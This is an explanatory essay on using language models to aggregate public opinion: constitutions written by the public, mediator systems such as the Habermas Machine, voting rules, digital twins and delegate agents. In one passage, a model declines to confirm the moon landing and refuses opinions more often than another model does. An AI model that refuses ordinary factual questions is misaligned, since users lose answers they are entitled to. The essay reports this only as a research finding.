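The researchers kept the public's top 95 ideas because Anthropic's existing "constitution", a written list of principles on which it already trained its models, contained 95 separate ideas. They merged statements with the same meaning so that repetition wouldn't give an idea more weight, as it does in pooled text. Then they reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

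During training, a language model used these instructions to choose the better response in each pair, and its choices provided the feedback. The participants' sentences served as criteria for judging responses, so the model did not learn to write like the participants. The researchers selected each principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts between them, so contradictions like the one in the councillors' report could enter the training unnoticed.

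The researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, which only the public's principles mention. It was also more willing to explain that the moon landing was real, whereas the other model declined to answer.

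On a test that compares a model's answers with American opinion polls, the public's model scored two to three percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think it refused to give opinions more often because the public had asked for impartiality. If so, it resembled the public less because it followed the public's request. A model that speaks for a group should match the group's answers, but these participants were deciding how a tool should behave, and a survey score doesn't measure whether the tool behaves that way.

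Huang and colleagues say they have no direct measure of whether the model follows its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. People from a separate paid pool compared the two models' responses and found them about equally helpful, which does not show whether the 1,002 participants would recognise their own principles in the result.

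### Accurate predictions and members' consent

Comparing a model's output with a group's survey responses tests whether the model can predict what members say. Even if it can, members could still reject its words or object to having a model speak for them at all. Suh and colleagues recommend their model for piloting surveys but don't present it as a replacement for respondents.

More recent work on online communities comes closer to measuring approval, but still doesn't measure it directly. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) trained models on posts from eating-disorder support groups and from Russian-language communities that document conflict. Their method treats a reply as acceptable if it resembles replies that the community left up and engaged with in similar conversations, and trains the model to prefer such replies. The judges were other language models,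 whose verdicts the researchers had checked against those of experts on 200 examples. They preferred the result to that of plain fine-tuning on the same text in 57.6% of comparisons for the eating-disorder forums and 55.3% for the Russian-language groups, a small gain. Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance isn't endorsement or consent, because it reflects the values of those most able or willing to take part.

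Denmark's Synthetic Party went furthest in claiming to represent people who hadn't taken part. An artists' collective and a non-profit foundation launched it in May 2022 with a chatbot, Leader Lars, as its figurehead. Hearing (2022), in *Fortune*, reported that the bot drew on the policies of Danish fringe parties from the previous 40 years and embodied the values of 20% of the population. Harrison Dupré, writing for Futurism, describes these people as voters whose parties have no seats in parliament, while Dataconomy describes them as Danes who don't vote. Accounts of the text the bot drew on also differ. On his university page, the party's founder, Asker Bryld Staunæs, mentions "non-voter documents" as well as manifestos.

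People who found a party and write its manifesto are unusually committed to politics, so their text is weak evidence about people who stay at home on election day. Even a perfect fit to the manifestos would not show that the model represented non-voters. A non-voter who disagreed with Leader Lars had no letter to withdraw and no draft to reject. The bot also gathered data from Discord, a chat platform where anyone could talk to it, but these users were self-selected. The party needed 20,000 signatures to stand in the November 2022 election, and Dataconomy reported that it had 11. Almost nobody, then, had agreed to let the party represent them. The count is not good evidence of how Danes would have judged its policies, because most had probably never heard of the party.

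## How does a trained mediator write a statement for a group?

Developers of mediator models have the people who wrote the opinions also read and rate the group statement. During training, these ratings shape the next version of the model. By contrast, nobody asked Danish non-voters whether they agreed with the Synthetic Party's programme.

### From several opinions to one statement

Bakker and colleagues sorted 3,211 participants into 746 groups of four or five. Each group met online for up to an hour and considered four questions about British politics in turn, such as whether to renationalise the railways. The researchers wrote 152 example questions and had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style. They removed any generated questions that were confusing or likely to draw extremist replies, which left 2,922.

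For each question, participants first rated a bare position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", and then had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.

The fine-tuned model receives the question and all the opinions in its prompt and writes 16 draft statements. The drafts differ because the model picks tokens partly at random and because the researchers shuffled the order of the opinions for each one. The reward model then scores every draft for every person, which takes 80 predictions for five residents and 16 drafts. Of the five opinions, it uses only B's to predict B's score. A social welfare function combines the five scores for each draft, and the group reads the draft with the highest combined score.

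Bakker and colleagues collected ratings and trained models in two cycles. In the first, they had no fine-tuned model, so they prompted the ordinary Chinchilla for drafts. In the second, the newly trained models wrote the drafts. The researchers ended up with 3,880 statements for training the writing model and 10,434 pairs of ratings for the reward model. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of about a third of those who supplied training data because their two ratings of the same statement differed too much. From the reward model's data, they also dropped pairs of ratings that were only a point apart.

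The quality threshold for the writing model's examples is unclear. The main text of the paper gives a mean of at least 6 out of 7, but the appendix gives a mean above 5 for the training examples and above 6 for the examples used to decide when to stop training. Either way, the researchers filtered by quality and ignored agreement at this stage, because they wanted the model to keep producing drafts with different positions for the reward model to choose from.

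In one published example, the question was whether to lower speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the reductions around schools. The chosen statement described the current limits as appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. All three participants could find part of their own view in it. But it left out any reduction in limits, though two of them had asked for at least some, and it included education, which none of them had suggested.

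### How much should the least satisfied person count?

Let uᵢ be the predicted agreement of person i with a draft. Bakker and colleagues combine the n predictions with a family of social welfare functions:

W_α(u₁, …, uₙ) = [(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W₁(u₁, …, uₙ) = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

The parameter α measures inequality aversion, or how much extra weight low scores receive. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean, which economists call utilitarian. When α is 1, it gives the geometric mean. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score in the group. This limit is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person.

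Suppose one draft has predicted scores of 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, and another has predicted scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4.

| Predicted scores | Mean (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Minimum (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5.0 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 | 4.57 | 4 |

The first draft, which three people love and two oppose, scores highest under the mean. The second, which nobody loves or hates, scores highest under both the geometric mean and the minimum. The choice switches to the second draft when α is a little under 0.6, so a moderate aversion to inequality is enough to rule out the draft that two people oppose.

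Bakker and colleagues had the model choose statements by three functions, the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum, then asked groups to rate all of them. They found no reliable difference between the functions. Each function's statement should have scored highest by that function, so the one chosen by the minimum should have had the highest minimum rating. None of the three showed this advantage. In the one comparison where the result was clearly different from chance, the statement chosen by the mean had a higher minimum rating than the one chosen by the minimum, contrary to the intended effect.

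Bakker and colleagues suggest that a draft with a high mean also tends to please the least satisfied member, so all three functions favour similar drafts. The two drafts in the table may be an unusual pair. If the 16 candidates are all mild compromises, the choice of function makes little difference.

The way the reward model learns could be another reason. In the standard method for training on pairs, the model's scores r for two statements s and t imply a probability that the person prefers s:

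p(s over t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(s) − r(t)))

Training depends only on the difference between the same person's scores for two drafts. Suppose the model's scores for A were three points too low on every draft. The model would fit A's past choices equally well, so nothing in the training data would correct the error. Choosing by the mean would still give the same draft, because every draft's mean would fall by the same amount. But A would probably have the lowest score on all 16 drafts, so choosing by the minimum would give A's favourite. A council that set α high to protect its minority might therefore protect someone else.

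In one experiment, groups of four rated three of the model's statements alongside one another's opinions. Participants rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time. On about half the questions in the main test, at least one group member had disagreed with the rest about the bare position, such as "We should lower the speed limit". In 41% of those cases, the model produced a statement that everyone at least "somewhat" agreed with. Both comparisons are fairly easy to win, though, because the opinion writers had no reason to please the others, and almost any qualified statement will divide people less than a bare position. A fairer test would compare the model with a person trying to write for the whole group.

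### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind tested its next system, the Habermas Machine, against that opponent. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments on the system with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

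Typically, five people each write an opinion in private, in 65 words on average, and a fine-tuned Chinchilla model writes 16 candidate statements. A smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion weights, then predicts how each person would rank all 16. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winning statements, which the participants then rank themselves in a real election.

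Each participant then writes a critique of the winning statement. The model receives the critiques, the original opinions and that statement, and writes 16 new candidates. These go through another simulated election and another real one. Finally, participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose the five residents have three drafts: close the street, try closing it at weekends, and keep it open. B and C rank closure first and the trial second. D ranks the trial first and closure second. A and E rank keeping the street open first and the trial second. The trial beats closure by three to two, because A, D and E prefer it, and beats keeping the street open by three to two, because B, C and D prefer it. It therefore wins the election,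 although it would come last if only first choices counted, with one vote while the other drafts had two each.

Sometimes no draft beats all the others, for example when the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories that lead from one draft to another. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and a draft wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

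If the reward model underrates every draft for A by three points, A's ranking stays the same. This kind of error could distort the minimum in the earlier system, but it doesn't affect the simulated election, though the election still depends on the reward model to rank the drafts correctly for each person. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed its statements.

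Participants never read one another's opinions or talk to one another. Professional mediators sometimes work this way too, meeting each side privately before they make a proposal, which is called caucus mediation. People may be franker when nobody else is listening. They also learn about the others only from what the mediator includes.

### Did people prefer its statements?

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received some training in writing group statements and earned a bonus of up to about half their basic pay for statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

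That is a modest lead over amateurs who had a few minutes to write, and we can infer little from it about how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Participants tended to prefer longer statements, but their stronger endorsement of the machine's remained after the researchers controlled for length. The experiment had no critique round, so the 56% figure applies only to first drafts.

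Another 155 people, who were not in the groups, judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the amateurs', better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

After the critique round, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases across three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total. To test whether they liked it more only because they had worked on it, the researchers had 50 new groups compare revised statements based on their critiques with statements written without them. People again preferred the statements that used the critiques, so the critiques probably improved the text.

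*habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes one session from the study's supplementary materials, on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mostly argued against it. It also recommended that the government find ways to raise turnout without forcing anyone to vote, an idea no participant had mentioned. After the critiques, the new drafts changed only small details. Four of the five participants ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote, and one still disagreed.

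The turnout idea is a good example of what a mediator can contribute, because people who value participation and people who dislike compulsion can both support it. The participants could endorse the idea once they had read it, but it didn't represent the opinions they had submitted, since none of those opinions proposed it. An official would therefore be wrong to read the statement as a record of what the group had brought to the discussion.

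### Why did groups become less divided?

To measure division, Tessler and colleagues asked people before and after the sessions whether they agreed with each bare position. They took the difference between the shares of the group on each side. A group split three to two scores 20 percentage points, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two split adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In one of the three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. However, participants said their view had stayed the same after 60% of discussions and had moved closer to the group's after 30%. More of the movement was towards the existing majority.

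These changes could have come just from learning what other people thought. The researchers therefore had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions, with no mediator and no group statement. Their groups were no less divided afterwards, which is good evidence that the mediation had an effect that reading alone did not. But people in this experiment couldn't answer one another, ask questions or write critiques, so we can't tell from it how the machine compares with an ordinary conversation.

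Human mediators seem to have had a similar effect. Groups also converged in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's, and according to *habermas machine*, the two kinds of mediator increased agreement by about the same amount overall. The cause may therefore be the procedure, in which somebody proposes a shared position and everyone considers it. A council that wanted less division could get some of that benefit by having a volunteer write the statements, at least in a group of five.

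Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the positions that others in their group had started with. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement lets people change their perspective. The same pattern would also appear if some people were already close to changing sides, and therefore both liked the statement and moved. This analysis can't separate the two explanations because the researchers did not randomly assign people to better or worse statements.

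The largest test in a realistic setting was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for such assemblies, chose 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met for an hour a week over three weeks, discussed nine questions and heard no expert witnesses. Most of the study's 5,734 participants came from an online platform that pays people to take part, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a survey of AI in deliberation, describes them all as a representative sample.

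Division fell by about as much as it had in the earlier groups. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction, and they found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

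Separate groups may reach the same conclusion because they found the same good arguments, or because they read statements by the same model with the same slant. Tessler and colleagues checked for a slant by measuring whether the statements in each group leaned towards "agree" or "disagree" compared with the group's own opinions. They found no reliable link between this lean and the direction in which people's opinions moved, which makes a simple political bias less likely. The check would miss a subtler bias, such as consistently giving more space to one side's strongest argument without changing the recommended position.

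The researchers preregistered their main analyses and published their questions and data, which makes the results easier to trust and check. But the team that built the machine also ran the assembly as a replication. An independent repeat of the comparison, preferably with experienced mediators, would add more than another experiment by DeepMind.

### What an endorsement leaves open

A resident's endorsement of a group statement shows that the resident finds it acceptable. This is useful to know, and few methods of summarising a consultation include such a check. A statement that ignores most of the group is also unlikely to get a high average rating. Bakker and colleagues found that people agreed less with a statement when the model had not seen their opinion, so the ratings don't come only from good generic writing.

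Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people prefer the model's statements. Those statements also received more "excellent" ratings for quality, so people may partly be agreeing with good writing. A statement can also win everyone's support and still be wrong about the facts, since neither system checks what participants write.

Who writes the statement may also matter. Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had produced the statements. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the study in a letter to *Science*, which the research group MINT summarises in its *Letter in Science (2025)*. They worry that people trust the machine because they think it is objective, and that this trust may rest on misunderstanding its designers' choices, such as how to count rankings. A resident who knew that another voting rule would have picked a different statement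 might trust the machine less. The worry seems reasonable, but testing it would take an experiment that showed people the same statement with different authorship labels.

Other people may trust a mediator less because it is an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, found that participants were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI helped to run it, which they call the "AI penalty". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that the effect was stronger among people who were already sceptical of AI. The participants reacted to a description and hadn't read any statements, so some might change their minds after trying it. If they stayed away instead, a council that used a mediator model would hear less from AI's critics, and a high endorsement rate among those who took part wouldn't reflect their views.

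Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never asked people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus. On this reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, and a machine that searches for the most acceptable wording may make it harder for people to work out their views for themselves. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy behind the design. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, he argues that choosing what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine preferences already implies a view of what deliberation is for.

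In 2026, Tessler and colleagues gave a partial answer. They use "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement such as "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y" would count, and could set the agenda for a vote. This is a sensible aim, and such a statement would probably be more useful to the five residents than a forced compromise. But the system learned from how strongly people agreed with statements and wasn't trained to describe disagreement accurately, so whether it does depends on whether people happen to rank such statements highly.

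Tessler and colleagues also accept that private mediation can't do much to build trust or empathy between participants. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Five strangers who will never meet again can manage without trust, but residents who must live with the closure, and with one another, may need it more than they need a well-worded statement.

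The machine can predict how people will vote, but its simulated election should not replace the real one. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) shows that such predictions can be weak without a specially trained reward model. Its researchers applied voting rules to the writing process itself, token by token, and used an ordinary chat model to stand in for each person. They tested the stand-ins on 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements, checking whether the model, after reading a person's opinion, gave a higher probability to the statements that person had rated highly. The link grew stronger as the model read more of the opinion, but it was still fairly weak when the model had read everything.

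Simulated groups may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 groups who had discussed a logic puzzle. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the main comparisons, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right. Unlike the question about the high street, a logic puzzle has a correct answer, and Shao's agents held a discussion instead of ranking drafts. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the round in which the residents vote for themselves.

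That round gets harder as the group grows. With thousands of opinions, a model that aims for endorsement might produce short, bland statements, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody could easily check whether it had invented an opinion. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every level. They have not tested this, and a minority view held by one person at every table might disappear in the first round even though 100 residents share it.

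The machine also doesn't reduce the work of taking part. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them.

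## Can a model stand in for each participant?

If each of the five residents had a digital representative, none of them would have to read drafts or come back for another round. The council would model each resident separately, have the models write, critique or vote in the residents' names, and then combine the results. A would get one representative and one vote, like everyone else, despite having written 2,000 words. Residents could also check their own models. E, for example, knows best whether a text in E's name is right. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* points out that researchers can test one citizen's agent against that citizen's stated preferences, whereas an agent for a whole party also has to preserve the differences among its members.

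### What does a good representative reproduce?

An obvious answer is the person's exact words. People don't always word things the same way, so Jarrett and colleagues put this standard in terms of probability. In every situation x, a perfect clone of E would give every possible text u the same probability that E would:

π̃(u | x) = π(u | x)

They consider it too strict to require a clone of each participant, which would have to match even the person's spelling mistakes. Suppose E would answer a draft with "I'm against this unless the buses can get through", and the model writes "Keep the bus route or I can't support it". A mediator would probably make the same revision in response to either.

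The standard is also too weak, because it applies to each text separately, while a group process has several steps. A perfect clone would lead to the same result as E, but training produces only approximate clones, and small errors can grow. If the model usually sounds just like E but leaves the buses out of one critique, the mediator may drop them from the next draft. The group could then recommend closure with no exception for buses, even though a word-by-word comparison might show only a small error.

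Jarrett and colleagues therefore define a good representative by its effect on the outcome. Let π stand for how the real participants behave, and π̃ for the same group with models in place of one or more of them. A procedure τ, such as a mediator with one round of critiques, turns their behaviour into a final outcome ω. Q(ω) lists how good that outcome is for each participant. The measure is

R(π, π̃) = max over τ and Q of ℒ(𝔼[Q(ω) | π, τ], 𝔼[Q(ω) | π̃, τ])

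where 𝔼 is the average over many runs and ℒ is the gap between the two averages. The researchers call this "representativity", although zero is the best score. Taking the maximum means that a representative has to do well under every procedure and every way of valuing outcomes in the chosen set. Jarrett and colleagues prove that every clone meets this standard. They also prove that a model can meet it without being a clone if some feature of the text, such as its style, never affects how good the outcome is for anyone.

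This definition also has a weakness. If a procedure ignored A, any model would lead to the same outcome as A and so count as a perfect representative under that procedure. This would be true even of a model that argued for closing the street, which A strongly opposes. Testing several procedures makes this less likely, but Jarrett and colleagues tested only one.

### Replacing real critiques with generated ones

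Their data came from the Habermas Machine experiments and covered 2,290 participants in 1,662 episodes, each of which was one group's discussion of one question. The researchers set aside 330 episodes for testing. These involved new questions as well as new people, so a model couldn't do well by memorising what people usually say about a particular question.

The fine-tuned models came in two sizes, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (weights). They improved most when the prompt included a person's opinions and critiques on up to three other questions. Adding demographic details to these brought almost no further improvement, and demographic details alone did much worse.

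In one example about a wealth tax, the participant accepted the tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger fine-tuned model's response accepted the tax and included the same warning, while the smaller one's accepted it without the warning. Without fine-tuning, the larger model's response questioned whether the country should have the tax at all, which would have badly misrepresented the participant.

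The larger model did best on the test critiques after 10 training steps of 128 examples each, less than a quarter of the 5,484 critiques available. This may be because it could already infer a person's view from the prompt and mainly had to learn how people write critiques. The researchers used the same test episodes to decide when to stop training and which information to include, so the results are probably a little too favourable.

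In the main test, the researchers replaced real critiques with generated ones and compared the mediator's revised statements with those it produced from the real critiques. A reward model, which they call a payoff model, scored both versions. Critiques from the fine-tuned models caused little or no loss in predicted agreement, whether they replaced one participant's critique or everyone's. Critiques from the original models caused a significant loss.

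A second language model acted as the rater and chose between the statements. With one critique replaced, all the models did about equally well, and even the weakest scored only 13 points below the real critiques. This is probably because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. With all the critiques replaced, the weakest model scored 30 points below the real critiques, and the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

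No participant read the critiques that the models wrote in their names, or the statements that resulted. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest test. The models also wrote only the critiques, after each participant had already given an opinion on the same question. If E missed the consultation altogether, a model would have to work out E's opinion as well, and this experiment doesn't show that it could.

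### Predicting votes that people never cast

Augmented democracy is a proposal to represent each citizen with a software agent. In an election, voters choose between parties or candidates, each with a fixed bundle of policies. César Hidalgo suggested in 2018 that agents could instead learn each citizen's preferences and express them policy by policy. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested part of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election.

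Visitors to a website had chosen between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The data included 267 people, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as their age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. Llama 2 got 76.7% right, and three others got between 69% and 70%. Random guessing would get 50%.

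The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing people always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals over one from outside his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models had learned more than party loyalty, because they also got 65% to 77% right when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction.

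The models had seen none of the test participants' choices. Two people with the same age, sex, education, location and politics would get the same prediction for the same pair of proposals, so the model stands in for a type of person rather than for each participant. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some predictions depended on which proposal came first.

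The results for the whole group look more impressive. Gudiño and colleagues gave each proposal a win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it. They then compared the win rates in a small sample with those among all 267 people. Win rates from a random 5% sample, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

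This improvement doesn't require accurate models of individuals. Thirteen people made about 430 choices, so each proposal came up only about a dozen times, and its win rate was partly luck. A model that had learned which policies are generally popular could correct much of the resulting error. The gain hardly depended on which personal details the researchers included, which suggests that most of it came from this general knowledge. Augmentation worked even better when the researchers predicted further choices by people whose other choices were in the training data. Gudiño and colleagues think this was because the model had been trained on some of each person's own preferences. They conclude that language models aren't ready for use in a full system of this kind.

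### How much of the individual does a digital twin capture?

A more ambitious approach is to give a model hundreds of one person's answers, or a long interview, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a lossy representation, because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

The best-known result is encouraging. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had language models answer a long-running social survey in their place. Because people don't always give the same answers twice, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by how accurately that person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that the interview-based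 models scored 0.83 on this measure, compared with 0.74 for models given only demographic details.

Accuracy also varied widely between questions. GPT-4o gave the right answer 89% of the time on a question about the respondent's family at age 16, but 33% of the time on whether the government spends too much or too little on space exploration. The first is a fact that could easily come up in an interview about someone's life. A council would mostly be interested in opinions like the second.

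Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the project's first twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury shopping, and asked the twins the same questions. To find out how much the personal data helped, they also ran the model with less information about each person, and with none.

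| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. It can be high even if the twins give the same answer for everyone. Suppose B, C and D rate a proposal 5 out of 7, and A and E rate it 3. A model that answers 4 for everyone misses this disagreement completely, but its accuracy is still 0.83 because each answer is off by only one point, a sixth of the scale.

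Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers. The full set of answers improved it, but 0.197 is still weak. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. On average, the twins' mean answer differed from the people's by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues say is roughly the error you would expect from asking ten people at random.

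*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on personality questionnaires. Many of the models tested stayed close to people's average answers, and only a few combinations of model and personality trait showed clear signs of matching the individual.

Better use of the same data may help a little. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a language model reorganise 100 people's survey answers into each person's background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. The resulting twins were just over one percentage point more accurate than twins given the raw answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested a method that learns which past answers matter for which new questions. With one small model, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 57% to 62% in one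 round of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another.

A council might do better than these experiments suggest. More than half of the questions behind the Twin-2K-500 twins were about personality, while the council would have E's own letters about traffic. Jarrett and colleagues found that a person's own writing on political questions was more useful than demographics. But *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that even the interview study only compared recorded answers and didn't test whether a model could pass for the person in conversation. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* adds that accurate predictions alone don't establish how many people researchers can avoid asking.

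### What happens when the agents write alone?

*Habermolt* reports on a public website where people delegate deliberation to agents. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. The agents rely on prompting, without fine-tuning. Each agent interviews its user and stores notes in a text profile, which later goes into its prompt. At intervals set by the user, the agent goes through the open deliberations and joins those that its notes seem to cover. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement. The user doesn't have to be present or know that the deliberation is taking place.

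Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and it first interviews them on the topic. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Opinions were less similar when they followed a topic interview, averaging 0.649, than when agents wrote them alone, averaging 0.745. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another as those written alone, at 0.747.

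Longer profiles went with slightly less distinctive opinions. The correlation between a profile's length and its opinion's similarity to the others was +0.15.

Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may already have more unusual views. People can also agree, so similarity alone doesn't prove that an agent misrepresented its user. But it seems unlikely that two-thirds of a group would have chosen the same opening words. The agents were probably using the model's default way of writing about the subject when their notes contained little useful information.

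This matters for any plan to model people separately and combine the results later. If five models made unrelated mistakes, some would cancel out in a vote, but if all five drift towards the same mild compromise, the weekend trial might win even though nobody's real preferences counted. Having one representative per resident prevents A's long letter from dominating the result, but a bias in the underlying model still could.

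To test how well the site combines opinions, the researchers also compared its winning statements with ones that a language model wrote from all the opinions in a single step. Two other language models read each agent's profile and opinion and judged which statement suited that agent better. Among the clear verdicts, one judge chose the site's statement 62% of the time and the other 93%. Both rated the site's statements as vague, giving them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. The result is hard to interpret because the judges disagreed so much, and a statement that suits an agent's profile may still not suit the user.

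### Who can correct a representative?

Users of the site can edit everything their agent produces, including its notes, opinions and rankings. A weekly email shows each user a recent action that seems likely to have misrepresented them. But only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the council couldn't treat the lack of revisions as approval.

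Correcting the agent's notes also doesn't correct its earlier opinions. If E changes the notes in June, the opinions from March stay as they were unless E finds and edits each one, which becomes more work the more the agent does. The site doesn't record whether a user revised an opinion because the agent got it wrong or because the user had changed their mind. The council would need to know which, since a change of mind may show that deliberation is working, while an error means that earlier results might be wrong too. *Habermolt* recommends asking users which it was, and storing notes in separate parts that can be traced to the opinions they influenced. The profiles in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* already show which past answers led to a prediction.

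A wrong prediction about someone's views can be especially convincing when it comes with a recording of that person. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a tool that teaches students to find common ground. An AI interviewed 90 American workers about the minimum wage and about hiring local or foreign applicants. Students write a policy, a language model predicts each interviewee's support for it, and the students can listen to clips from the interviews. The predictions matched the interviewees' own earlier votes on two policies 82% of the time, but nobody had voted on the policies that students wrote, so the accuracy of those predictions is unknown. The model also chooses clips that support its prediction. If the prediction is wrong, a student could hear a real person seeming to argue for something that person opposes. Ravi and colleagues say that they don't mean the tool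 to replace the public's voice, and the risk is small in a classroom exercise, but it would be serious in a council meeting.

E might agree to an interview about traffic without agreeing to have a model vote on parking in E's name. Consent therefore has to cover the subject and the use as well as the data. If a council predicts the choices of residents who never took part, it has no consent from them. Gudiño and colleagues made similar predictions for Brazilians outside their sample, but those people had volunteered their choices for the experiment. A council could reasonably treat such predictions as a rough poll, but counting them as votes would attribute to residents decisions they never made.

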